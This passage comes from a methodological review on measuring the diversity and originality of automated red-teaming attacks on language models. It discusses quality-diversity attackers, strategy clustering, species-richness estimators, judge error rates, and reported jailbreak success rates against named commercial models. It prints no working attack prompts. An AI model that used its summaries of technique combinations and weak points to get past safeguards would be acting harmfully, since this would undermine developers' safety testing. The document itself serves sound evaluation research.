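| Ruby Teaming, a later variant | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| Reinforcement learning for harm alone | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
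| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

GFlowNets train an attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, so that it doesn't settle on the single best one. Wang and colleagues report gains of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage over the best earlier methods. These match the average relative gains over GFlowNets on the three targets, where coverage rose by 18 to 23 percentage points.

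Nearly all the improvement comes from filling many more cells. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average quality of an attack, meaning how harmful it is, and this is similar for both methods. On the Llama model it is about .69 for the new method and .70 for GFlowNets, and on the other two targets it is .62 against .67 and .86 against .82.

The comparison favours the new method because its attackers were trained on the same grid used to measure them, while GFlowNets had no reward for filling cells. Much of the coverage may also come simply from asking the model for an attack in each cell. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to write attacks for a requested cell, and before any reinforcement learning it already covered 75% to 83% of the grid, slightly more than GFlowNets did. The results are good evidence that an attacker can learn to fill a specified grid,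 but weaker evidence that it finds more kinds of fault.

### When the label is wrong or missing

Mistakes in assigning attacks to cells tend to raise measured coverage. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 messages in one style, and a classifier mislabels 5% of them, spreading the errors evenly over the ten other styles. Each of those styles receives about five messages by mistake, so all eleven appear covered. Real errors are probably spread less evenly, but a single error is enough to make an empty cell appear covered.

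Samvelyan and colleagues avoid using a classifier because it can be inaccurate. They put each attack in the cell they requested, which assumes that the language model wrote what they asked for. Wang and colleagues instead have judges label the finished attacks. Their version of Rainbow Teaming covered only 40% to 66% of the grid, possibly because many attacks did not fall in the requested cells. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies also used different grids and starting attacks.

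To see whether their results depended on one judge, Wang and colleagues had a second model relabel the styles. The new method's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10% but were still higher than those of GFlowNets on every target. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that either judge sorts attacks as an experienced tester would. Wang and colleagues leave collecting human feedback on the style labels to future work.

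A grid fixed in advance has a worse problem, because it has no place for a new kind of attack. Wang and colleagues' style judge must assign every attack one of eleven numbers. If an attack used a crossword clue for the first time, the judge would presumably file it under word play, with puns. If that cell already held a pun with a higher harm score, a grid that keeps one attack per cell would discard the clue. The search could therefore discard its most original attack with no change in coverage.

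Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed and suggest discovering them automatically. An easy partial fix is to let the judge label an input "none of these" and have people read the inputs with that label.

### Categories that come from the data

In WildTeaming (2024), Liwei Jiang and colleagues mined real conversations between users and chatbots for tactics people had used to get around safety training, and grouped similar tactics into thousands of clusters. A tactic that nobody had thought to list can form its own cluster. However, the clusters cover only what users had tried by the time the conversations were collected. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two tactics must be to count as one, and a stricter threshold produces more clusters from the same conversations.

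Another approach is to search for the categories themselves. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for descriptions of user queries that lead a model to break its character specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. A description might combine a language with a subject. For the museum, one could be "The visitor writes in Japanese. The visitor wants help with a puzzle."

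Each such category covers many wordings of a query, so rewording a query doesn't create a new category. Rahn and colleagues want categories general enough to occur in real use and specific enough to cause failures reliably. They contrast this approach with fixed sets of test questions, which miss rare failures, and with methods that optimise a single attack, which often produce text no real user would write.

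These categories are harder to count than cells. A puzzle in Japanese belongs to the category above, but also to "puzzles" and to "messages in Japanese", so a longer list may only describe the same fault in more ways. An open-ended list also has no known total, so a tester can't compute coverage, and fifty categories might be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

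Ecologists have the same difficulty with insects in a rain forest. They can't collect every insect, and they don't know how many species there are, but they can get a clue from how often each species appears in their traps. If most of the species in a trap appear only once, the next trap will probably contain some new ones. If every species has turned up dozens of times, there is probably little left to find with that kind of trap.

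The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. If *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

If we shuffle the *n* observations, the last one is new to the sample only if its species appears nowhere else in it. The chance of this is *f*₁/*n*, and one more observation hardly changes that chance if the sample is large.

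The uses for a paper clip, a garbage bag and a rope that Forthmann and colleagues sorted provide a convenient example.

| Object | Uses that one person gave | All responses | Chance that the next response is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper clip | 113 | 1,401 | 8.1% |
| Garbage bag | 154 | 1,607 | 9.6% |
| Rope | 112 | 1,648 | 6.8% |

For the paper clip, 113/1,401 is about 8%, so roughly one response in twelve from a similar person should be a use that nobody in the sample gave. The estimate is approximate, partly because people seldom repeat themselves within a list. The sample is too small to show how rare any one of the 113 uses is, but their total number gives a fairly good indication of how many uses are still missing.

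*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods into software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the path it takes through the code as its species. In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours, and 447 paths occurred only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

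The fuzzer had found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the next input can't be more likely to cause a crash than to produce a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is therefore an upper bound on the probability of exposing an error. A red team that finds no failures could in principle give a similar upper bound, provided that it sorts the target's replies finely enough for any failure to count as new.

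A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the total number of species. It adds the species already seen to *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them twice, so the estimated total was

4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70) = 6,371

Böhme's estimate after a full week was 5,408, when the fuzzer had found 5,392. Compared with that estimate, the earlier figure was about 18% too high, even though Chao's formula should give a lower bound.

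For attacks, each strategy cluster would be a species. Böhme gives a version of the estimate for attacks that combine two strategies, in which the tester divides the number of strategies that occur once by the total number of labels. If 300 attacks carry 450 labels and nine strategies occur once, the chance that the next label is new is about 9/450, or 2%.

### Comparing attackers at equal size

An attacker that makes more attempts will usually find more kinds of attack. Ecologists correct for differences in sample size with rarefaction, which estimates how many species the larger sample would have contained if it had been as small as the other one. The tester draws many random subsets of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and averages the number of kinds in them. The tester can also calculate the expected number exactly by adding up each kind's chance of appearing in such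 a subset.

Suppose the museum's second attacker got its 300 successes from 200 messages about clothes, 70 about the garden, 29 about the flood and one about the painting of a storm. A third attacker has only 50 successes, but they cover the same four subjects, so both attackers found four kinds. A random 50 of the second attacker's successes would almost always include clothes, the garden and the flood, but would include the painting only one time in six. That averages about 3.2 kinds, compared with the third attacker's four, so the third attacker is more varied when the sample sizes are equal.

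Sample size can change which attacker appears to find more kinds of attack. Imagine one attacker that divides its successes evenly among four kinds, and another that gets 90% from one kind and 0.5% from each of 20 others. In samples of 10 successes, the first shows 3.8 kinds on average and the second 2.0. In samples of 100, they show 4.0 and 8.9. Testers should therefore compare attackers at several sample sizes, because a short test would make the second attacker look repetitive, even though a longer one would show developers far more kinds of attack.

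### What an adaptive attacker breaks

Böhme's estimates assume that the chance of finding each species stays roughly constant during the test. Many attackers violate this assumption by design, because they learn from earlier attempts.

Suppose an attacker rewarded for novelty tries each of the 100 possible kinds of attack once. Because every kind has occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack is new is 100/100, but the true chance is zero. Böhme excludes testing tools that systematically avoid repetition for this reason. A finished Rainbow Teaming grid keeps only one attack of each kind, so applying the formula to it would produce the same mistake.

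An attacker rewarded only for success causes the opposite error. As it increasingly repeats one successful strategy, strategies that appear only once become a smaller share of its output and the estimate falls towards zero. A tester could mistake this for a sign that the target has few faults left, when the attacker has stopped trying new strategies.

Böhme's fuzzer learned too, since it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new paths. Ten minutes into the test, it had run 70.5% of the library's code, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. It reached 83.3%, because one discovery had led to many others. Such surges became rarer as the test went on, and most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point. A fuzzer of this type eventually runs out of discoveries to learn from and behaves almost like one that doesn't learn. An attacker whose training continues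 may never reach that point, particularly if the target is also training.

The safest remedy is to stop training both models and draw a fresh sample of attacks, each in a separate conversation. The estimate then describes the attacker at that point. The tester can also check the estimate by drawing more attacks. If the estimate is that 2% of attacks will be of a new kind, about 20 of the next 1,000 should be.

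Freezing the models doesn't fix errors in sorting. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. If a program puts 20 of 1,000 clothing questions into clusters of their own because of odd wording, the estimate rises from 0% to 2% without any new strategy. Very broad categories lower the estimate. With only seven families, as in Tava's study, each one will probably have occurred many times in a long run, so the estimate will be close to zero however many new tricks appear within them.

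The estimate also applies only to what this attacker can find. Böhme compares the problem to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. All 800 of the first attacker's successes were about clothes, so no kind occurred just once, and the estimated chance that its next success is of a new kind is 0%. That is probably about right for this attacker, but it leaves out a kind of attack that this attacker doesn't find, in which asking about the garden gets the museum's chatbot to talk about the weather.

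## Building and validating an originality score for attacks

A tester can measure an attacker's success rate, diversity, number of strategies and several kinds of originality, and these measures may rank two attackers differently. Which measure to trust depends on what the tester wants to claim. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of success rates often poorly support claims that one system is safer or one attack method is better. Their way of checking such claims also works for originality.

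### From a concept to a number

The method comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured disputed concepts such as democracy. It separates four levels that red-teaming studies tend to treat as one.

| Level | Safety of the museum's chatbot | Originality of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | How easily visitors can make it break its rules | How good the attacker is at finding new attacks |
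| Precise definition | The probability that one message, drawn from a stated range of visitors' messages, gets it to mention the weather | The probability that one attempt succeeds by a strategy missing from the museum's file on 1 January |
| Procedure | A set of messages and a success judge | A frozen file, a rule for sorting attacks and a success judge |
| Observed number | 46% | .02 |

A definition can be precise and still miss the concept. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a reply unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The procedure can also fail to match the definition. They examined ten prompts that another research group had labelled as political requests forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy, and judged that complying would clearly break the policy in only one case.

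One of two proposed conditions for comparing success rates is conceptual coherence, which requires the rates to estimate comparable quantities. Red-teaming studies can fail this condition when they give one method more tries than another, which is much like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

The other condition is measurement validity, which requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. If α is the true probability of success, the expected success rate is

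expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of real failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose two systems are equally safe, with α = .50 for both. The judge has a TPR of .76 and an FPR of .16 on the first system, and .90 and .30 on the second. The expected rates are

.76 × .50 + .16 × .50 = .46

.90 × .50 + .30 × .50 = .60

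The second system looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so reporting its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. The museum could easily run into this if its judge searches replies for the letters "rain", because it would wrongly flag a chatbot that often gives directions to the train station.

A tester can hand-check a sample from each system to estimate the two error rates, then solve the formula for α. For the first system, α = (.46 − .16)/(.76 − .16) = .50. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method, and correcting for them where they differ a lot.

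Originality scores have the same problem, and it may be worse because new attacks are rare. Suppose two attackers, one that writes plainly and one that writes ornately, each produce new attacks 5% of the time. A sorting program recognises 80% of the new attacks from either attacker, but it mistakes 2% of the plain attacker's old attacks for new and 15% of the ornate attacker's. The program would then label .80 × .05 + .02 × .95 = 5.9% of the plain attacker's attacks as new, and .80 × .05 + .15 × .95 = 18.3% of the ornate attacker's. The ornate attacker would look about three times as original because of its prose style.

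### The claim comes first

A tester who knows the file can check whether a single attack is new to us. Showing that attacker B finds more new working attacks per attempt than attacker A also requires a fair comparison of two runs. Showing that B is more inventive requires evidence from several targets and goals, for the reasons Baer gave about people's creativity.

Some red-teaming doesn't need an originality score. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that aim only to show that a failure exists, which can find problems nobody had thought of. If the museum only wants a list of things to repair, it can make one by reading the successful messages.

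The rest of this section uses the middle claim as its example because that is the claim a developer choosing between attackers would most want to make.

### A reference set with a date

Attacks change quickly. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 time-stamped attacks on chatbots from February to December 2023, along with 19,650 harmless requests. They trained a detector, a program that flags attacks, on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. A tester still using February's attacks as a reference set in December would probably have counted as new some attacks that had been circulating for months.

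This is another reason to score every attacker against the same dated reference set. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, has a cut-off date of July 2026. Its 98 sources include security advisories and incident reports as well as research papers, which matters because many attacks never appear in a paper.

The reference set should also include whatever the tester gave the attacker. If the attacker started from 50 example attacks, a slightly altered copy of one isn't a discovery. Nobody can list everything in the attacker's training data, so it is safer to describe an attack as "missing from the reference set" than as "invented by the attacker".

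The museum could keep two sets, one for its own past tests and another for published attacks, and report novelty against each.

### When two attacks are the same

The number of different attacks in a collection depends on how we decide that two attacks are the same. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) contains 8,414 records of malicious "skills", which are files that give AI agents extra instructions or abilities. Removing exact copies leaves 7,562 different texts, and also ignoring formatting such as blank lines leaves 7,539. The benchmark separately groups files with a similar structure, but doesn't use any of these levels as the definition of "same attack".

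Rules based on text catch only copies, while rules based on technique are at the other extreme. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models using 67 basic techniques, which can be combined and filled in to make more than 100 million different attacks. An attacker that produced a million of these would be rated highly original if the tester counted variants, but unoriginal if the tester counted techniques.

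Truong-Le and colleagues use a rule that seems close to what testers need. They count two attacks as different if they work by materially different mechanisms, exploit different parts of the system, or differ in some other way that changes the attack process, such as the access they require. A change of wording, target model or objective isn't enough. By this rule, a crossword clue that gets the museum's chatbot to mention rain and one that gets it to recommend a rival museum are the same attack.

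Even with written rules, people found it hard to agree on what to count. Two coders independently recorded 280 and 251 attacks from the sources. Only 164 of the 367 distinct entries (45%) appeared on both lists. When both coders had recorded an attack, they agreed fairly well on which of eight classes it belonged to (.75 after correcting for chance). Reporting only the .75 would make the coding look much more reliable than it was. After resolving the disagreements, the researchers had 284 attacks.

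When it's unclear whether two attacks should count as one, the museum could ask whether a single narrow repair would stop both. This test is imperfect, since a repair as broad as refusing all questions would stop every attack, but it ties the count to repairs, which the museum cares about.

The scoring rules should also specify in advance how to treat combinations of known techniques. In Mednick's theory, creative people combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, so it would be odd to treat every combination as unoriginal. But 67 techniques allow 2,211 pairs, and an attacker could work through them mechanically. Recording new combinations separately from new techniques avoids having to decide whether the combinations count as original.

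### Letting effectiveness in

If a creative attack must be both original and effective, a single creativity score must combine the two. The simplest rule is to average them, but then an attack with no originality can make up for it by being effective. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, object that such a rule would give a high score to an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is original but useless, and to a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal.

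Multiplying the scores fixes this, because a zero on either one makes the total zero. Kim and Runco's complaint about multiplication is that it pushes middling scores down. A product that scores .5 on originality and .5 on usefulness gets .25. They propose a weighted geometric mean instead:

creativity = *U*^α × *O*^β, where α + β = 1

*U* is usefulness, *O* is originality, and the weights set how much each one matters. With equal weights, two scores of .5 give .5, and a zero on either one still gives zero.

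The table applies these rules to three imaginary attacks. Effectiveness is the share of repeated tries in which the attack works. The gate excludes attacks that work less than 10% of the time and gives the rest their originality score.

| Rule | Original but unreliable (*O* = .9, *U* = .2) | Fairly familiar, reliable (*O* = .4, *U* = .8) | Exact copy, always works (*O* = 0, *U* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
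| Average | .55 | .60 | .50 |
| Product | .18 | .32 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | .42 | .57 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, 80% weight on originality | .67 | .46 | 0 |
| Gate | .90 | .40 | 0 |

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so both rank attacks in the same order, though the mean gives more readable numbers. Unequal weights can change the ranking, as the fourth row shows, and Kim and Runco leave the choice of weights to the evaluator's context. A laboratory could therefore pick the weights that favour its own attacker, unless it has to state them before seeing the results.

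A few failed tries are also weak evidence that an attack's effectiveness is zero. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five tries in a row, and a product or geometric mean would then give it a combined score of zero, however original it is.

Kim and Runco's longer formula can include intentionality, which they set to zero for anything made purely by AI. Every automated attack would then score zero, which follows from Runco's view of machine creativity but makes the formula useless for comparing attackers.

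A gate seems the best choice for counting new working attacks because it is easy to explain and needs only one threshold. Kim's system for scoring mathematical solutions also uses a gate. A program first rejects answers that break the problem's rules, then compares the rest with a time-stamped set of earlier answers. The tester should still record originality and effectiveness separately.

### Length, budgets and instructions

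The best way to control for length is to set a common limit before the test and then compare attacks of similar length, as Tava did for diversity. Statistically subtracting the effect of length afterwards is riskier, because some original ideas take more words to carry out.

Comparisons between attacks can mislead when the attacks get different numbers of tries, even if every measurement is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The study sampled 392 replies to each harmful request for its own method and counted the request as a success if the best-scoring reply was harmful, but it sampled only one reply per request for the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − .99³⁹² = 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested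 a Llama 2 model using requests with no attack added, 83% of the requests succeeded within 50 tries.

Originality is just as sensitive to extra tries, so a fair comparison fixes both the number of messages each attacker sends to the target, including practice messages, and the number of attacks it may submit for scoring. Otherwise, one attacker could privately generate 10,000 messages and submit the strangest 100.

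The instructions matter too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, examples and how precisely they named a harm. They then had a language model rewrite five sets of instructions from real exercises, each for three risk areas at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacker model followed each version to write 100 attacks for each of five targets, 22,500 in all.

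| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

A typical change of risk area shifted the odds of success by an estimated factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). The figures for examples and definitions are less certain than those for risk area because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

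Feffer and colleagues measured success but not originality, so their results don't show which instructions produce newer attacks. Instructions are still likely to affect originality. Feffer and colleagues cite creativity research in which telling people to "be creative" can help them come up with ideas, depending on their other constraints. Examples could plausibly raise success and lower originality if the attacker copies them. Attackers being compared should therefore get the same instructions, ideally in several versions, and the tester should publish the instructions and add any examples to the reference set.

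### A novelty score already in use

At least one red-teaming study already reports how many of the vulnerabilities it found were novel. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a collection of known attacks, called seeds, and have a language model write new ones and repeatedly alter them. They report 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, 12 of them novel. Three human experts found 12 vulnerabilities in total with the same number of queries, and the best competing program found 23.

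The equal budgets are a strength, but the novelty figure is harder to interpret because the paper defines novelty in two ways. One definition is an expert's rating, from 1 to 10, of how undocumented or uncommon a failure is compared with benchmarks and public reports. The other is distance from the seeds and from patterns in public benchmarks. If a very unusual message elicited a well-known failure, an expert might rate the failure 2, while the message's distance score could be high. The paper doesn't explain which definition produced the 12, or how distant or rare something had to be to count as novel.

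It also gives no formula for the distance and no date for the reference set. Wei and colleagues say they measured how well the experts agreed, but report no figure. The program makes its attacks by altering the seeds, so a high score for distance from the seeds may also show only that it altered them a lot.

Novelty is then combined with three other qualities in a weighted average, with weights of .4 for severity and .2 each for breadth, novelty and reproducibility. A completely familiar vulnerability that scores 1 for novelty and 10 for everything else gets 8.2 out of 10. The researchers call any finding that scores 7.0 or higher "high-severity", so novelty can change a finding's severity label. A finding that scores 7 on the other three qualities gets 6.8 if its novelty is 6 and 7.0 if its novelty is 7, although the harm is the same.

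The same study gives some reason to want a novelty score. When the researchers removed the requirement that attacks be diverse, the number of vulnerabilities fell from 47 to 39, but the number of novel ones halved, from 12 to 6. If the novelty labels are sound, the total alone would have greatly understated the loss of novel vulnerabilities.

### Two attackers compared

Suppose the museum tests two attackers under the same instructions and sorts their successes into strategy clusters. Attacker A's 40 successes fall into clusters of 25, 10, 3 and 2, and only the smallest cluster is missing from the reference set. Attacker B's 10 successes fall into six clusters. Three of these clusters, containing 4 of the successes, are missing from the reference set.

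| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 40 |
| Successes | 40 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | .40 | .25 |
| Strategy clusters found | 4 | 6 |
| New clusters | 1 | 3 |
| Successes in new clusters | 2 | 4 |
| New successes per attempt | .02 | .10 |
| Expected clusters in ten successes | 3.0 | 6 |

A has the higher success rate, but B produces five times as many new successes per attempt. New successes per attempt equal the success rate times the share of successes that are new, which is .40 × .05 = .02 for A and .25 × .40 = .10 for B.

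The last row uses rarefaction to compare the attackers at ten successes each. A random ten of A's 40 successes would miss its smallest cluster with probability (30/40) × (29/39) = .56, so the probability of including it is .44. The same calculation gives .59 for the cluster of three, .96 for the cluster of ten and almost 1 for the largest. The four probabilities add up to about 3.0.

The budgets are still unequal, because A had 100 attempts and B had 40. On average, a random 40 of A's attempts would contain 16 successes in about 3.4 clusters, and 0.8 of those successes would be new. B found 6 clusters and 4 new successes in its 40 attempts. Sampling A's attempts this way is fair only if A didn't change during its run.

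None of these differences is certain. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −.02 to .32, so even A's advantage could be due to chance. Only six successes are new. If each was equally likely to come from any of the 140 attempts, B would get at least four of them about 6% of the time. The museum should run both attackers for longer before it buys B.

B's lead also depends on earlier decisions. If someone finds an old forum post describing a cluster that holds two of B's four new successes, B's rate falls to .05. The success judge matters even more. If it labels 10% of failures as successes, B's 30 or more failed attempts would produce about three false successes, nearly enough to account for all four new ones. A person should check every new success, since there are only six.

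If the museum wants to test whether last month's repairs worked, it should probably choose A. A succeeded with known strategies 38 times (.38 per attempt), while B did so 6 times (.15 per attempt).

### How to validate the score

The calculations above assume that the score measures originality. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have validated an originality score for attacks against human ratings or later outcomes. Validating a score against human ratings is quite feasible, but validating it against later outcomes is less so.

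The study would start with several hundred attacks of widely varying length, written by people and by several models, including failed attacks and some gibberish. A panel of experienced testers would rate each attack's originality against a dated list of known strategies, without knowing who wrote the attack. Each tester would also independently sort the attacks into clusters. The study should report how often testers agree that two attacks are the same, including attacks that only one tester set apart, because Truong-Le and colleagues' coders differed most on those.

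The researchers would next compare the panel's ratings with scores from trained models and scores based on rarity and distance in meaning. They should calculate the correlations separately for attacks written by people and by each AI model, since scoring models may give higher scores to machine-written text.

Agreement with the panel isn't enough to validate the score, because people may not rate novelty separately from quality. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) examines reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that asked reviewers about novelty in 2022 and 2023. The reviewers' novelty scores were inseparable from how well the research was carried out. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, an automated novelty score was higher for the accepted paper 83% of the time, but a program that measured only quality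 might have done the same. People rating attacks could similarly give high originality scores to attacks because they are well written or because they worked.

The benchmark therefore adds tests based on principles that any novelty score should satisfy. Testers could write similar ones for attacks.

| Change | What a valid originality score should do |
|---|---|
| Submit an exact copy of an attack in the reference set | Give the lowest score |
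| Reword or translate the copy | Stay close to the lowest score |
| Add neutral sentences to any attack | Hardly change |
| Keep an old attack's subject and style but change how it works | Rise clearly |
| Add an attack to the reference set and score it again | Fall to the lowest score |

Distance in meaning would probably fail the fourth test, since it mostly reflects what a text is about. These tests are easy to run because the tester knows the right answer in advance and needs no raters.

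To check for the fluency problem, the researchers could draw random samples of 100 and 1,000 messages from the same run. The attacker's average score should be about the same in both. The researchers should also compare long and short attacks within one strategy cluster, where length should have little effect on the score.

The hardest test is whether the score predicts failures that people find later. The researchers would freeze the reference set, score the attacks, wait perhaps a year, and then check which strategies had appeared in real use or in other people's tests. If successful strategies with high originality scores appear more often than random rewordings of known ones, the score is measuring something useful. If none appears, the attacker may have found faults that only a machine would exploit.

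This would need many strategies. If 20% of the high-scoring strategies later turned up, against 10% of a comparison group, the researchers would need about 200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Truong-Le and colleagues found only 284 different attacks in their review, so no single laboratory is likely to have enough.

A quicker version could use attacks from the first months of an existing time-stamped collection, such as Piet and colleagues'. Researchers would choose two equally large sets with similar success rates, one with high originality scores and one with low scores. They would train a detector on each set and compare how many of the later attacks each detector missed. This would test whether original attacks make better training data, which is much of the reason for wanting them.

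The common attacks in the low-scoring set may prepare a detector better if most later attacks are slight variations on earlier ones. Piet and colleagues found that reusable attacks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining every week on its own labels, which cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. However, their collection contains only attacks that people wrote in 2023, and automated attacks may change faster.

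### Do defenders need originality at all?

A developer might reply that this is a lot of work to measure the wrong thing. Harmful replies hurt users whether or not the attack was original, so a defender should first test every known kind of attack for every serious kind of harm.

There is good evidence that attacks don't need to be original to work. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their 67 mostly public techniques on four leading models. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the combinations worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one risk area, as did 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimate that finding one such combination cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

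When experts chose the combinations, they found far more that worked than the random search did, 385 out of 500 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. But they succeeded most in the same risk areas as the random search (a rank correlation of .93), and the researchers conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective without uncovering different ones. However, the experts had the same 67 techniques to choose from as the random search, so these results are little evidence of what a new technique would find.

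Known defences also need more testing. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific attack to a specific safeguard. Nobody had evaluated the safeguard against that attack in 382 of these cases (58%), and only 32 of the other 278 showed strong protection.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, recommends starting with a test specification that lists the kinds of attack to cover, the minimum number of tests for each, how difficult they should be and what counts as a failure. The chapter argues that without one, nobody knows how much of the possible range a red team has covered. Searching for novelty doesn't ensure broad coverage. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover all six of their risk categories, their program still found 10 novel vulnerabilities, but only two categories met their standard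 for coverage.

So the objection is right about what to do first, but it is less convincing for a developer that has already done it. In the same tests by Timm and colleagues, neither the random nor the expert combinations produced a widely effective attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the same list on those models again would teach their developers very little, and the models' next serious failure will probably come from an attack that isn't on the list.

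The museum could first test every forbidden subject with every strategy in its file and fix any failures. It could then use its remaining attempts on the attacker that finds the most new working strategies for each subject, and add those strategies to the file for the next round.

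## Judging the novelty of AI-driven research and discovery

AI systems now propose research ideas, search for unknown enzymes and prove theorems. People judge the novelty of this work with much the same methods that psychologists use to score creativity tests, such as listing uses for a brick. They ask experts, count unusual combinations, measure distance in meaning or prompt a language model. These methods also have much the same faults in both settings. But a research idea usually takes far longer to test than an adversarial attack, so experts often have to rate its novelty before anyone knows whether it works.

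### Ideas rated before anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from people and from AI. They paid 49 researchers who study language models to write one idea each, within ten days, for a new way of prompting such models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people and which from AI. As in the consensual assessment technique, the judges were independent experts, but they worked from written definitions of each quality they rated.

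Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the ideas in one style so that reviewers couldn't identify the source from the writing. In a small check, experts correctly distinguished AI ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. The reviewers saw 49 human ideas, the agent's 49 top-ranked ideas, and 49 that one of the researchers picked from the agent's output.

| Average review score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
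|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could have been due to chance.

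The comparison put the human writers at somewhat of a disadvantage. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas only in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and kept the best. Each side was therefore judged by its best answers, but the agent chose from a very long list while many writers had only one idea. This is a fair test of what a laboratory could get from the agent, but not of whether a typical AI idea is more novel than a typical human one. The AI ideas were also longer, at about 1,190 words compared with 900, and rewriting the style didn't remove that difference.

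The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gives 66% and 72% for reviewers at two AI conferences, who read finished papers. Average ratings of 49 ideas can still be informative, but a laboratory shouldn't put much trust in a few reviewers' scores for a single proposal.

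### After a hundred hours of work

The same group then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of 19 human ideas or 24 AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea.

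| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

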